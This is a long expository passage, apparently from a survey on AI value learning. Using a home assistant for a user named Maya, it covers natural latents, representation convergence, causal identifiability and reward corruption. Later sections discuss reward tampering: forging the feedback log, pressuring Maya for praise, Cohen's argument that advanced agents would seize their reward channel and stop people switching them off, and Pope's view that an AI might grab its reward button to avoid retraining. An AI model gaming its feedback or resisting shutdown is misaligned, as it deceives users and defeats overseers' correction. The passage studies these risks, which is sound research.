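A further difficulty is that Maya's preference is a fact about Maya, whereas a strawberry is outside the person who labels it. A rule against paths through the person would therefore exclude P along with R. To exclude only R, the designers would need to know which parts of the world model represent Maya's wanting and which represent her speaking.

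Cutting off access to the world model's model of Maya would not be enough either. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter that cannot reuse the predictor's model of people can learn its own, and that this may still be simpler than honest translation. The designers could try to stop the whole system from learning about people, but this seems hard in practice, according to a summary printed below *A naive alignment strategy*. It would also defeat the purpose of an assistant meant to find out what someone wants.

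### Concepts that different learners share

The remaining proposal relies on the *natural abstraction hypothesis* rather than a penalty. This hypothesis, associated with Wentworth, holds that the structure of the world will lead a wide range of learners to the same high-level concepts. If "what this person wants" is one of those concepts, a learner might adopt it with little prompting. *Alignment By Default* builds on this idea but puts the overall chance that AI ends up aligned without special techniques at only about 10%.

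Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of the hypothesis precise. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* over them if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Temperature is their standard example. Any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium can be used to work out the temperature almost exactly, and two chunks that are not too close together are roughly independent once the temperature is known.

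Their translation theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a latent that satisfies mediation. They agree on the probability of every possible observation and on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever such latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The two parts, X₁ and X₂, are independent given Bob's latent, so it must contain any information they share. Redundancy means that Alice's latent is information the parts share, so Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, if every latent Bob could use determines Alice's, then X₁ and X₂ must each determine it, because the parts are trivially independent given either one and Bob could use either as his latent. Alice's latent is therefore a function of each part, which is the redundancy condition.

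Small violations of the two conditions weaken the guarantee only slightly. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times and notes which side came up more often in each batch of 1,000. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines that majority to within 0.12 bits. Small differences in the agents' predictions are more damaging. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that two agents with almost the same predictive distribution can have natural latents that carry substantially different information. Maya and her assistant surely don't predict everything alike, so this limits what the theorem can guarantee about them.

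Where the theorem applies, it answers the structure question of which variables a world model contains. If Maya's concept of a right room is natural, a suitable assistant has to represent it. That would help, but it doesn't make the value concept refer to P unless P is natural and its rivals are not.

R and S are also natural latents, at least approximately. Suppose Maya's phone also records what she says. Given her words, the errors of the phone and the microphone are independent, and either recording nearly determines the words, so R is close to a natural latent over the two recordings. S is an exact natural latent over two backup copies of the log. For P, the two parts might be what Maya says and whether she fetches a jumper. With the noisy figures used earlier, hearing what she says leaves 0.58 of 0.97 bits of uncertainty about P. Reading the log leaves 0.36 of 0.96 bits about R, and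 reading a backup leaves none about S, so S ranks highest on redundancy, followed by R and then P.

Maya's taste in rooms lasts for years, so a single evening may be an unfair test of P. Her episodes could instead be split in two, as Wentworth and Lorell do with rolls of a die. The first 500 rolls and the second 500 each give about the same estimate of the die's bias, and the two halves are independent given that bias. Each half of Maya's episodes would reveal the rule that connects rooms to her verdicts, and if she is sometimes polite, that rule includes her politeness. Her taste alone then fails the mediation condition, because the halves still share information about how polite she is. The natural latent over her reports is therefore her way of reporting.

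There are also many report-like concepts. What Maya says to guests, what she says to her mother and what people in general say about living rooms are all stable patterns that help with prediction. The more of these concepts a world model contains, the more likely it is that one fits the labels better than P does. Lewis's appeal to natural properties met much the same objection.

Children offer some evidence on the other side. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must narrow down the possible referents almost completely before they hear the word. A child who learns "strawberry" this way ends up with a word for the fruit and not for whatever an adult calls a strawberry, although both meanings fit every example. Human learners evidently have some bias towards upstream causes, at least in cases like this. Whether neural networks share that bias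 is an empirical question.

### Whether models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some are trained on images and others on text. Recent work has narrowed this claim considerably.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. For two unrelated representations with d₁ and d₂ dimensions and n examples, one quantity on which many scores depend averages d₁d₂/(n − 1) when it should be zero, so wider networks look more alike. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best match, so depth also raises the scores. Gröger and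 colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the examples, which destroys any real correspondence, and counting only the similarity that exceeds what shuffled data produce. Most of the global convergence disappeared. Different networks still tended to agree on which examples are closest to a given one, though not on how close they are.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains the disagreement between studies by ordering the criteria from weak to strong. Overlap between neighbours is near the weak end, whereas the Platonic hypothesis claims agreement at the strong end. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the scores that survive differ from those that vanish in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is not simply between local and global similarity.

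Some of the similarity does not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. On a score where 1 means identical geometry, randomly initialised models reach 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612. The trained models are most alike in the layers that process the input, and much less alike in the computation that leads to an answer. The similarity is therefore weaker where it matters for Maya's question, because a value concept has its effect near the point of decision.

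Shared training data may explain part of the remaining convergence among models. *An ontology of representations* argues that current systems converge on the human-scale world as filtered by human instruments and theories, rather than on one objective set of concepts. Human-written text consists largely of reports, so models trained on it could all acquire the same concept of what people say they want.

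Even perfect agreement between networks would not settle which hidden cause the value concept refers to. P, R and S sort the clean episodes identically, so each evening has the same neighbours under all three. Two assistants could therefore match on every similarity score while one values the room and the other values the log. *The Concept of Representation in ML* makes the related criticism that the Platonic hypothesis lacks a criterion for what a representation is about, and suggests studying what representations do when a system performs a task.

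### Which solutions networks prefer

Recent experiments suggest that neural networks are biased towards simplicity. According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), the preference for simple functions exists even before training. Mingard and colleagues (2025), discussed in *Solomonoff induction*, drew random weights for a small network and looked at which yes-or-no functions resulted. The probabilities of these functions resembled those implied by a popular compression algorithm. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews similar findings for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. In tests of whether they can handle longer inputs, transformers tended to learn the shortest program that fitted the data, when programs were written in a language designed to describe transformers. They also have trouble learning functions whose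 output is highly sensitive to small changes in the input. Neural networks in general learn slowly varying patterns before fine detail.

If the assistant's value concept has the log as an input, these findings favour S, because copying one input is about as short and insensitive as a function can be. If its only inputs are the thermometer and the light sensor, the findings favour a smooth rule about rooms. That is better for Maya, but the rule could be "warm rooms are good", which leaves out half of what she wants.

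Marty and colleagues tested how the preference changes with the amount of data. Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image contained three clues. The digit's shape determined the answer. Its colour was easy to use but unreliable. A small watermark was highly predictive, but using it required memorising many patterns. The theory predicts that learners rely on colour when data are scarce, then on shape, and finally on watermarks once the gain in accuracy outweighs the memorisation required. The networks switched clues in the same order as the best two-part compressors.

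So training can yield the intended concept with a moderate amount of data but not with too little or too much. Maya's slips would set the upper limit in her case. At a 1% error rate, encoding the errors under P would take 0.081 bits per episode. If a description of the log took 100 bits more than a description of P, a learner of this kind would therefore switch to S after about 1,240 episodes.

A more encouraging result comes from *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which researchers train a strong model only on the labels of a weaker one. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that a model at the level of GPT-4, trained on labels from one at the level of GPT-2, recovered a substantial part of the difference in performance between them. The strong model became more accurate than the weaker model it was trained to copy. In Maya's terms, it learned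 something closer to P than its labels were. Proposed explanations include the strong model's greater capacity, stronger regularisation, and stopping training before it has absorbed all the weaker model's errors.

Only some errors drop out in this way. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. The assistant may therefore filter out random microphone errors. But once it understands guests, it can represent the errors caused by Maya's politeness, so a more capable assistant may copy more of them.

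## Which interventions can separate the hidden causes

If designers cannot rely on the learner's inductive biases, they can still change how the data are generated. Intervening on one variable can separate causes that have always varied together. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, distinguish three kinds of intervention. A *soft* intervention changes how a variable depends on its direct causes. A *perfect* intervention removes that dependence, though the variable may still vary at random. A *do-intervention* fixes the variable at one value.

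Maya's report normally depends on whether the room is right. If guests make her more polite, that is a soft intervention on the report. If she reads "good" or "bad" from a shuffled pack of cards, it is a perfect intervention, and if she agrees to say "good" every evening, it is a do-intervention. Asking her to say the opposite of what she thinks is also a soft intervention, because her report still depends entirely on the room.

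### Breaking the tie between rotated causes

In the earlier example, we could not tell from the sensor readings whether the hidden causes were warmth and brightness, W and B, or the rotated pair U = (W + B)/√2 and V = (B − W)/√2. Suppose someone turns up the heating for a month, which raises the average of W by 2, and turns up the lamps in another month.

| Change | W | B | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
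| More heating | +2 | 0 | +1.41 | −1.41 |
| Brighter lamps | 0 | +2 | +1.41 | +1.41 |

Each change moves one variable in the true pair but both in the rotated pair, U and V, so a learner that assumes each change affects a single hidden cause can reject U and V. The same is true of a rotation by any angle θ that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees, because the extra heating moves the new variables by 2 cos θ and −2 sin θ, and neither is zero. Rotating by a multiple of 90 degrees only swaps the axes or reverses their signs.

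The assumption matters as much as the data. A heat lamp that raised W and B by 1.41 each would move U by 2 and leave V unchanged, so the same learner would choose the wrong pair. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues connect the assumption to the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis, which holds that changes in a distribution tend to come from changes in only a few causal mechanisms.

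### One perfect intervention per hidden variable

Warmth and brightness were independent, but P, R and S influence one another, which makes them harder to recover. *Causal representation learning* studies how to recover such hidden variables, and the graph that connects them, from measurements. Most of its theorems concern continuous variables, so let P be how well the room suits Maya, R how warmly she praises it, and S the score that the speech software logs.

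Squires and colleagues make four main assumptions:

- Each hidden variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise.
- Each measurement is a weighted sum of the hidden variables, and the measurements together determine all of them.
- The weights in the measurements never change.
- The learner has ordinary data and data from interventions that each change one hidden variable, but nobody tells it which one.

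Under these assumptions, one perfect intervention on each hidden variable is enough to recover the graph, the weights and the intervention targets. Once a convention fixes the scales, the only remaining ambiguity is a relabelling of the variables that respects the causal order.

The proof compares the inverse of the measurements' covariance matrix before and after each intervention. The two matrices differ in one direction if the target has no causes in the model, and in two if it does, because the intervention also cuts the target's links to those causes. In Maya's case the learner would find P first, because only the intervention on P changes the matrix in a single direction. It would then set that direction aside and look for the next variable whose remaining difference is in one direction.

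With fewer interventions, recovery can fail completely. In an example with one hidden cause, one hidden effect and two measurements, an intervention reduces the variance of the cause to a quarter of its original value, but there is no intervention on the effect. The measurements have variances of 20 and 13 and a covariance of −16 before the intervention, and variances of 8 and 6.25 and a covariance of −7 after it. These numbers fit both a model in which the first hidden variable causes the second and a model in which the two are independent, so we cannot tell from the data whether one causes the other.

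In the worst case, the learner therefore needs one intervention per variable, though some choices of targets may reveal more than others. If the learner could observe P, R and S directly, two interventions would be enough to determine the graph. The third is needed because the learner must also work out what the variables are.

These results assume unlimited data. In simulations with five hidden variables and ten measurements, Squires and colleagues found that the errors shrank as the sample size grew from 2,500 to 250,000. Maya's designers have 1,000 episodes, fewer than the smallest sample in those simulations.

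### Nonlinear sensors, soft changes and unknown targets

Relaxing the assumptions usually increases the number of interventions needed, but *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) is an exception. It allows sensors that mix the hidden variables nonlinearly, and one perfect intervention per variable still suffices if the hidden model is linear and Gaussian. The result excludes do-interventions, such as an agreement always to say "good", but would cover Maya's shuffled cards.

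If the hidden model may also be nonlinear, von Kügelgen and colleagues require stronger conditions. For two hidden variables, ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each are enough, unless the distributions are finely tuned to one another. For larger models, their theorem uses two different perfect interventions on each variable, and the learner must know which pairs of data sets share a target. Maya's designers would need six data sets. The measurements must also determine every hidden variable exactly, which a speech log alone cannot do.

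*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) covers linear models with more hidden variables than measurements. In these models, one perfect intervention per hidden variable is enough to recover the graph and the weights, but only if the noise is not Gaussian. We still could not determine from the weights how well the room suited Maya on a particular evening.

Soft interventions are easier to arrange, but they leave some variables mixed with their causes. According to *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023), a variable can stay mixed with one of its direct causes exactly when that cause also directly affects everything the variable directly affects. In the chain P → R → S, the log score S affects nothing, so it stays mixed with R. A learner could not distinguish the log score from the log score plus half the report. R does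 not stay mixed with P, because P has no direct effect on S. But if the speech software also scored Maya's smile, and she smiled whenever the room was right, whatever she said, then P would directly affect S and the learner could no longer separate her report from her preference.

Jin and Syrgkanis's method for linear models with non-Gaussian noise does not require interventions on one variable at a time. It requires at least as many environments as hidden variables, and the strengths of the causal links must vary enough between environments. It also assumes that every noise term has a different distribution. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) drops that last condition and lets the noise change between environments. Its algorithm first looks for a weighted sum of the measurements that is independent, in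 every environment, of the part of the measurements it cannot linearly predict. Such a sum must be a variable with no causes in the model, which is P in Maya's chain.

Changing several variables at once can reduce the number of environments needed. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) proves that for linear models this number grows only roughly with the logarithm of the number of hidden variables, even if the intervention targets are unknown. For any two variables, some environment must change the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Thirteen environments and a baseline can satisfy this condition for 1,000 variables. Three variables still need three environments, so Maya's designers could not use fewer.

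In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) allow almost any smooth, invertible mixing and soft changes to several unknown variables. They assume that each hidden variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. The environments must differ in many independent ways, and for Maya's three-variable chain their conditions require at least 13.

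The results differ on whether the distribution of P itself has to change, which matters most for Maya.

| Result | Hidden model | Environments | Must P's distribution change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | A baseline and one perfect intervention per variable | Yes |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any smooth model | Two perfect interventions per variable | Yes |
| Jin and Syrgkanis; Chen and colleagues | Linear, non-Gaussian | At least one per variable, with varied link strengths | No, if P has no causes in the model |
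| Lee and colleagues | Linear | About the logarithm of the number of variables | Yes |
| Ng and colleagues | Additive Gaussian noise | Many, with varied soft changes | Yes |

### Intervening on the log, the report and the preference

Intervening on S is easy and harmless because the designers can overwrite the log with random scores. They can also intervene on R if Maya agrees to read scores from cards for a few weeks. The main risk is that the routine annoys her enough that she would rather have the room to herself, in which case the cards would affect P too.

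It is much less clear what it would mean to intervene on P. The room suits Maya when it matches what she wants, so P depends on both the room and her wants. A perfect intervention would set whether the room suits her regardless of both, which makes no sense. The only way to change P is to change the room or what she wants.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) discusses a similar problem with total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL. In its simplified model, each extra unit of LDL raises a heart disease score by 2, and each extra unit of HDL lowers it by 1. In ordinary data, the score rises by 0.5 for each extra unit of total cholesterol. But someone who raises the total by one unit will raise the score by 2 or lower it by 1, depending on whether they add LDL or HDL. "Set total cholesterol to this level" could therefore describe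 several different experiments, and so could "make the room suit Maya".

The designers could change P by setting the room's heating at random. This is harmless within limits, and they don't need to know what she wants. However, it changes warmth as well as P. If the model contains warmth as a cause of P, they have intervened on warmth rather than on P itself.

The home assistant's designers could also change P by changing what Maya wants, perhaps by advertising to her, giving her a drug or keeping her rooms cold all winter. Few people would accept this from them. Even with her consent, it would change the wants the assistant is supposed to serve and violate the assumption that those wants are fixed.

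If P has no causes in the model, the linear, non-Gaussian theorems can recover it while its distribution stays the same, and the designers would only have to vary how frank Maya is and how well the microphone works. If the model also includes warmth and brightness as hidden causes of P, the theorems require the weights Maya gives them to vary across at least three environments, so her taste has to change. No one has to cause that change. It may happen naturally, for example if she wants more light in the weeks when she reads, but the learner would still need to know which evenings belonged to which period.

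### What the designers can learn without changing P

Squires and colleagues consider a model with one cause and one effect in which someone intervenes only on the effect. Designers face this situation when they can script Maya's report but leave her preference alone. The learner can work out which variable changed and which variable causes the other, but preliminary computations suggested that it cannot recover the weights.

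A small example shows what goes wrong. Let P and an independent noise term be Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let R be their sum. The assistant sees two readings, X₁ = P + R and X₂ = 2P + R, so the correct way to recover P is to subtract X₁ from X₂. Now suppose Maya reads her scores from cards, so that R is independent of P and has variance 4.

The cards do not affect P, so its variance is 1 before and after. A learner could therefore look for a combination of readings that the cards leave unchanged. Unfortunately, X₁ also passes this test:

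- Before the cards, X₁ is 2P plus noise, with variance 4 + 1 = 5.
- With the cards, X₁ is P plus an independent R, with variance 1 + 4 = 5.

Another complete model also fits both data sets, with P + R as the cause and 4P − R as the effect. A learner that adopted this model would mistake a mixture of Maya's preference and her praise for her preference alone.

A second pack of cards solves the problem. If its scores have a variance of 6, the variance of X₁ rises to 7, which rules out X₁. X₂ keeps its variance of 10 with this pack, but it failed with the first. Only P and its multiples pass both tests. Cards that raised Maya's average score would also work, because they would shift every combination except multiples of P. If the model also includes S, the designers would need to shift the average log score too.

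So the designers can sometimes find P without changing it, by changing everything else and looking for what stays the same. This works only if P is the only hidden variable they leave unchanged. But reading from cards also leaves the temperature, the weather and Maya's opinion of the room unchanged, so any mixture of these with P would pass the same tests.

Her opinion is the hardest of these to separate from P. In the carbon monoxide case, her belief about the room was false, but it comes before her report in the causal chain, so scripted reports cannot separate it from P. The designers would have to change her belief without changing the room, for instance by showing her a false air-quality reading. Interventions on the report and the log can rule out R and S, but they cannot distinguish P from the other upstream variables.

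### Which recovered variable is the person

Even a full set of interventions does not determine the order or scale of the hidden variables, as in ICA. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that further interventions of this kind cannot remove the ambiguity, because any intervention on the true variables has an equally sparse counterpart on the reordered and rescaled variables that produces the same observations.

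In a chain of exactly three variables, the causal order determines that the first is P, the second R and the third S. In a realistic world model, though, P has causes of its own, such as the boiler, the weather and Maya's upbringing. If the assistant valued whichever variable was furthest upstream, it might care about the weather.

The designers know which interventions they made, which is more than the theorems assume. If they overwrote the log in March, the variable that changed first in March is S, and they can label R the same way from the weeks with the cards. P is harder to label because they have no intervention that changes it alone. They would have to pick it out of the remaining variables some other way, such as from a description of what a preference is.

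Even if P is correctly named, it remains open which hidden cause the value concept refers to. The interventions can help answer this because they create evenings on which P, R and S disagree. But someone has to label those evenings, and labels taken from the overwritten log would always agree with S.

### An identified model can mispredict an action

Jørgensen and colleagues distinguish *interventions*, which are operations in a mathematical model, from *actions*, which people or machines perform in the world. Even a recovered causal model predicts the result of an action only if something specifies which intervention the action corresponds to.

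Their counterexample has two hidden variables, which could be how well the room suits Maya and how warmly she praises it. Both have variance 1 throughout.

| Situation | Average suitability | Average praise | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evenings | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Action 1: improve the room | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Action 2: give Maya cards | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 3: improve the room and fish for compliments | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

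The learner sees measurements from the first three situations. Actions 1 and 2 are perfect interventions on one variable each, so the learner can identify the model up to relabelling and scale. In this model, suitability causes praise, and raising average suitability by 1 raises average praise by 0.5. Action 3 raises average suitability by 1, but average praise goes up by 1.

Action 3 was never an intervention on suitability alone, because it also changed Maya's praise directly. The designers can say this because they know what fishing for compliments does, but they must not conclude it just because the prediction failed. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an action counts as an intervention only when its results match the model, then every model that fits the ordinary data passes every possible test. They also show that four reasonable-sounding rules for matching actions to interventions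 lead to this circularity when combined. Two of the rules are that an action which behaves exactly like some intervention in the model counts as that intervention, and that no action counts as two interventions with different effects.

To make a model testable, its users have to give up at least one of the rules. They could treat every action as an intervention on a single variable, in which case action 3 refutes the model. Or they could count only the simplest action that achieves a given change, which requires a measure of simplicity from outside the model. Either way, the designers need assumptions about all the actions the assistant might take, not just a guarantee about the observed environments. In related work, Yi and colleagues conclude that models that agree under every observed condition also agree under a new one only if the translation between their hidden variables still matches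 how the new condition changes each model's distribution.

This is a serious limitation for an assistant with a speaker and access to files. The designers can test the heating, the cards and the overwritten log one at a time, but the assistant could warm the room, flatter Maya and edit the log in the same minute. A model identified from the separate tests might predict the combined effect incorrectly.

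## Experiments by the learner and feedback it cannot influence

Like the designers, the assistant in Maya's house can intervene. If it has a speaker and access to the files, it can type "good" into the log on a cold evening, or pester Maya until she says the word, and then see which label arrives. These experiments make P, R and S disagree, so they break the tie, but unfortunately in favour of S.

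Suppose that training continues while the assistant acts, and that each evening's label is still whatever the log shows.

| What the assistant does | Label if it tracks P | Label if it tracks R | Label if it tracks S | Label received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the room cold and pesters Maya until she says "good" | bad | good | good | good |
| Leaves the room cold and types "good" into the log | bad | bad | good | good |
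| Gets the room right, but unplugs the microphone before Maya praises it | good | good | bad | bad |

Pestering Maya counts against P but does not distinguish R from S. Forging the log or unplugging the microphone counts against both P and R. S fits every result because the label is a copy of S. Suppose the learner that began with odds of 5:3:2 on P, R and S allows P and R a 1% error rate. One forged entry changes the odds to 0.05:0.03:2, which gives S a probability of about 96%. A second forged entry raises it to 99.96%.

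An assistant that understands its own training could predict these results without running the tests, so it wouldn't help much to forbid them.

The experiments show what causes the label, but the designers wanted the assistant to learn what the label was meant to indicate. Neither the experimental results nor predictable errors in the labels change a separate value concept unless the goal is, in effect, "whatever the label depends on".

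### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that advanced agents are likely to end up with a goal of this kind. They consider an idealised agent that learns about its goal from observation. If people send it a large reward to show that something in the world pleases them, it may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

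Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly states how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and software reads the digits and sends the number to a *reinforcement learning* agent, which chooses actions to maximise its total reward. The box removes the problem of measuring what people want. In Maya's house, it would be a gauge that displayed P directly, so no one would have to rely on her words.

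All the agent's past rewards fit both a *distal model*, in which reward equals the number on the box, and a *proximal model*, in which reward equals the number the camera records. The agent can test these models by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model.

The claim that no observation can refute the proximal model seems right, and it is almost true by definition. The agent finds out about its reward only through the camera, so a model that describes what comes through the camera cannot be wrong about the reward. The harder question is whether a real agent would consider this model, test it and then act on it. Cohen and his co-authors make six assumptions about this:

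1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. Agents built for narrow tasks may not need to.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that breaks this assumption. It judges each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible model predicts, so it avoids doing anything radically new.
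3. It has no very strong prior bias towards the distal model. A chess program probably does have one, because "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than a model that includes the computer on which the game runs.
4. Experiments are cheap compared with what the agent could gain. They are not cheap for a *myopic* agent, which cares only about its next few rewards.
5. The agent's range of actions is wide enough for it to take control of its reward, and it can find out how. This would fail if the agent and the person rewarding it were sealed in a room together, and the agent cared only about rewards it received before the door opened.
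6. An advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one in any contest that it can win.

The first four assumptions lead to the experiment with the paper, and the last two lead to much worse behavior. People would switch off an agent they caught covering the camera, so an agent that wants reward for a long time has to stop them from interfering. It would also keep finding uses for more resources, because it would always prefer to make losing control of the camera slightly less likely.

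A small calculation shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose that honest work earns Maya's assistant a "good" on 90% of evenings. It thinks there is a probability p that forging the log would earn a "good" every time, and otherwise forging would earn nothing. If forging works, the assistant gains 0.1 per evening over the N evenings that remain. If it doesn't, the assistant loses 0.9 once. The test is worthwhile when

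p × 0.1 × N > (1 − p) × 0.9

At p = 50%, ten remaining evenings are enough. At p = 1% it takes 892, and at one in a billion it takes about nine billion. A strong enough bias or a short enough horizon would therefore prevent the experiment.

One of Cohen's interviewers suggested creating such a bias by covering the camera a few times in training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the developers would need some signal for "doesn't count", such as a button. The proximal model could then become "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which is slightly more complex, while the distal model would stay the same. Cohen would like researchers to explore whether many such changes could make the proximal model too complex to consider. That may be difficult, since the same clause about the button covers every staged case.

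Cohen's follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, estimates how likely the assumptions are to fail for very advanced agents whose builders take no special care to avoid the problem. The estimates are deliberately optimistic, but Cohen still gives only a 10% chance that every such agent will violate at least one assumption. Cohen gives a 25% chance that the third assumption fails for at least 35% of these agents, but only a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90%.

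### Does a trained agent want reward?

The argument assumes that the agent chooses actions to maximise reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, denies that training usually produces such agents. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into a network. Rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever routines recognise rubbish, look for it and put it away, but it need not make the robot pursue reward.

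On this view, Maya's assistant could learn exactly what causes its labels and keep heating the room, just as a student can discover that the examiner never reads the second page and still write it properly. But the assistant might tamper with its feedback for another reason. Quintin Pope, who shares Turner's view, expects that an AI would probably want control of its reward button to stop further training from changing its values.

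Cohen answers with an example about video games. Suppose an agent has to play one unfamiliar game after another, 50 times each. It cannot know at first what counts as success in a new game, so to do well it has to watch the score, guess what raises it and act on that guess. The critics replied that people do this too, by starting with expectations about what success looks like and updating them for each game. Cohen considers this a description of reward maximisation. He thinks an agent that had learned to do it in games would also try it elsewhere and find that it worked.

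Cohen also thinks the dispute is partly about words. One person might say that a chess program only wants to win, and another that it is convinced reward comes only from winning. Both descriptions imply the same behaviour, and on Cohen's account both require a very strong bias towards the distal model, so the objection becomes a dispute about the third assumption.

The two sides also disagree about what people's behaviour shows. People mostly don't try to maximise the dopamine in their brains, which seems to support Turner. Cohen replies that people are a poor guide to an agent trained only on reward, because they have innate drives that did not come from reinforcement learning. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen says that some people want sex but not babies because evolution is slow and tests behaviour only in real lives. A training algorithm with a world model could also test behaviour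 in imagined situations, so it could, for example, prepare an agent for a world with sperm banks before any existed.

Turner's argument shows that training with reward need not produce an agent that wants reward, but not that the agent will want what its designers had in mind. Rewarding the robot could equally strengthen a routine for getting rubbish out of the camera's view. The stronger claim, that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value reward above all, is a prediction about what training produces, and the point about how reward works isn't enough to establish it.

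Cohen's reply shows that an agent that has to learn what counts as success as it works must treat some signal as evidence of success. But an agent playing a game might treat the score as evidence of how well it is playing, and want the score it would have earned without cheating. In ordinary play, it would behave exactly like an agent that wants the number on the screen.

Maya wants different rooms on different evenings, so her assistant has to keep learning from her. Cohen's reply therefore applies to it better than to a chess program. The assistant could use the log as evidence about what she wants, or it could make the log entry itself its goal. De Font Reaulx draws the same distinction in a set of slides. In the standard account of reinforcement learning, the agent both learns from reward and aims for it. In the alternative, a hidden quantity determines what is valuable, and rewards are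 observations of it. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even though they have received no new reward.

### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) show in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that an assistant that uses the log only as evidence can fail as badly as one whose goal is the log entry itself.

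They start from a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions, and each state has a reward. A *corrupt reward* Markov decision process gives each state s two rewards. The true reward Ṙ(s) is what the designers care about, and the observed reward R̂(s) is what the agent receives. A corruption function C connects them:

R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged in most other rooms. The agent doesn't know C or Ṙ, and its regret is the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows both.

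Their first theorem says that if any true rewards and any corruption are possible, then for every policy π

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × the largest worst-case regret of any policy

This is a *no-free-lunch* theorem, meaning that no method does well without assumptions about the problem. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world that replaces the true reward Ṙ with 1 − Ṙ and changes the corruption so that the agent observes the same thing in both.

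Suppose Maya's assistant chooses between room A and room B on each of 100 evenings, and the log always shows "good" for A and "bad" for B. In one possible world the log is accurate, so A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. In the other the log is always wrong, so A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. The assistant sees the same log in both worlds, so it chooses A on the same number of evenings, k, in each. Its regret is 100 − k in the first world and k in the second. These sum to 100, so at least one is 50 or more. Always choosing the same room gives a regret of 100 in one of the worlds, while tossing a coin each evening gives an expected regret of 50 in both. No policy has a lower worst-case expected regret than the coin.

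As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, this is unsurprising, because allowing every kind of corruption leaves no connection between the two rewards. Their second negative result is more worrying because it makes the problem much easier:

- The designers can guarantee that some states are free of corruption.
- At most a fixed number, q, of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt.
- The agent can always get from any state to any other, and can stay where it is.
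- High true rewards are common among the risky states.

They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that maximises expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence. For any q above 1, some set of environments satisfies all these conditions, yet each agent's worst-case loss in the long run is 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states. With ten risky states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

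The first agent fails because it goes to a corrupt state with a high reading. The second agent visits all the states, works out which one is probably best and stays there. In another environment in the set, though, the readings are exactly the same, but that state is really worth 0.1 and another is worth 1. No observation could reveal the agent's mistake. So even if the assistant's value concept refers to P, a faulty log that keeps recording Maya as happy in a room she dislikes may lead the assistant to settle there.

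### Verdicts from elsewhere

In these models, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the state corrupts the reward, the agent never gets evidence against the false reading. *Decoupled feedback* is feedback about a state or action that arrives by a route the state or action cannot influence. In the formal version, the agent in state s receives an evaluation of a randomly chosen state s′, which may differ from s.

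Everitt and colleagues point out that several existing methods already work this way. An agent that watches an expert's choices learns about the states those choices lead to. An agent that reads stories learns about the events they describe, wherever the agent is at the time. People can also carefully evaluate situations that the agent is not in.

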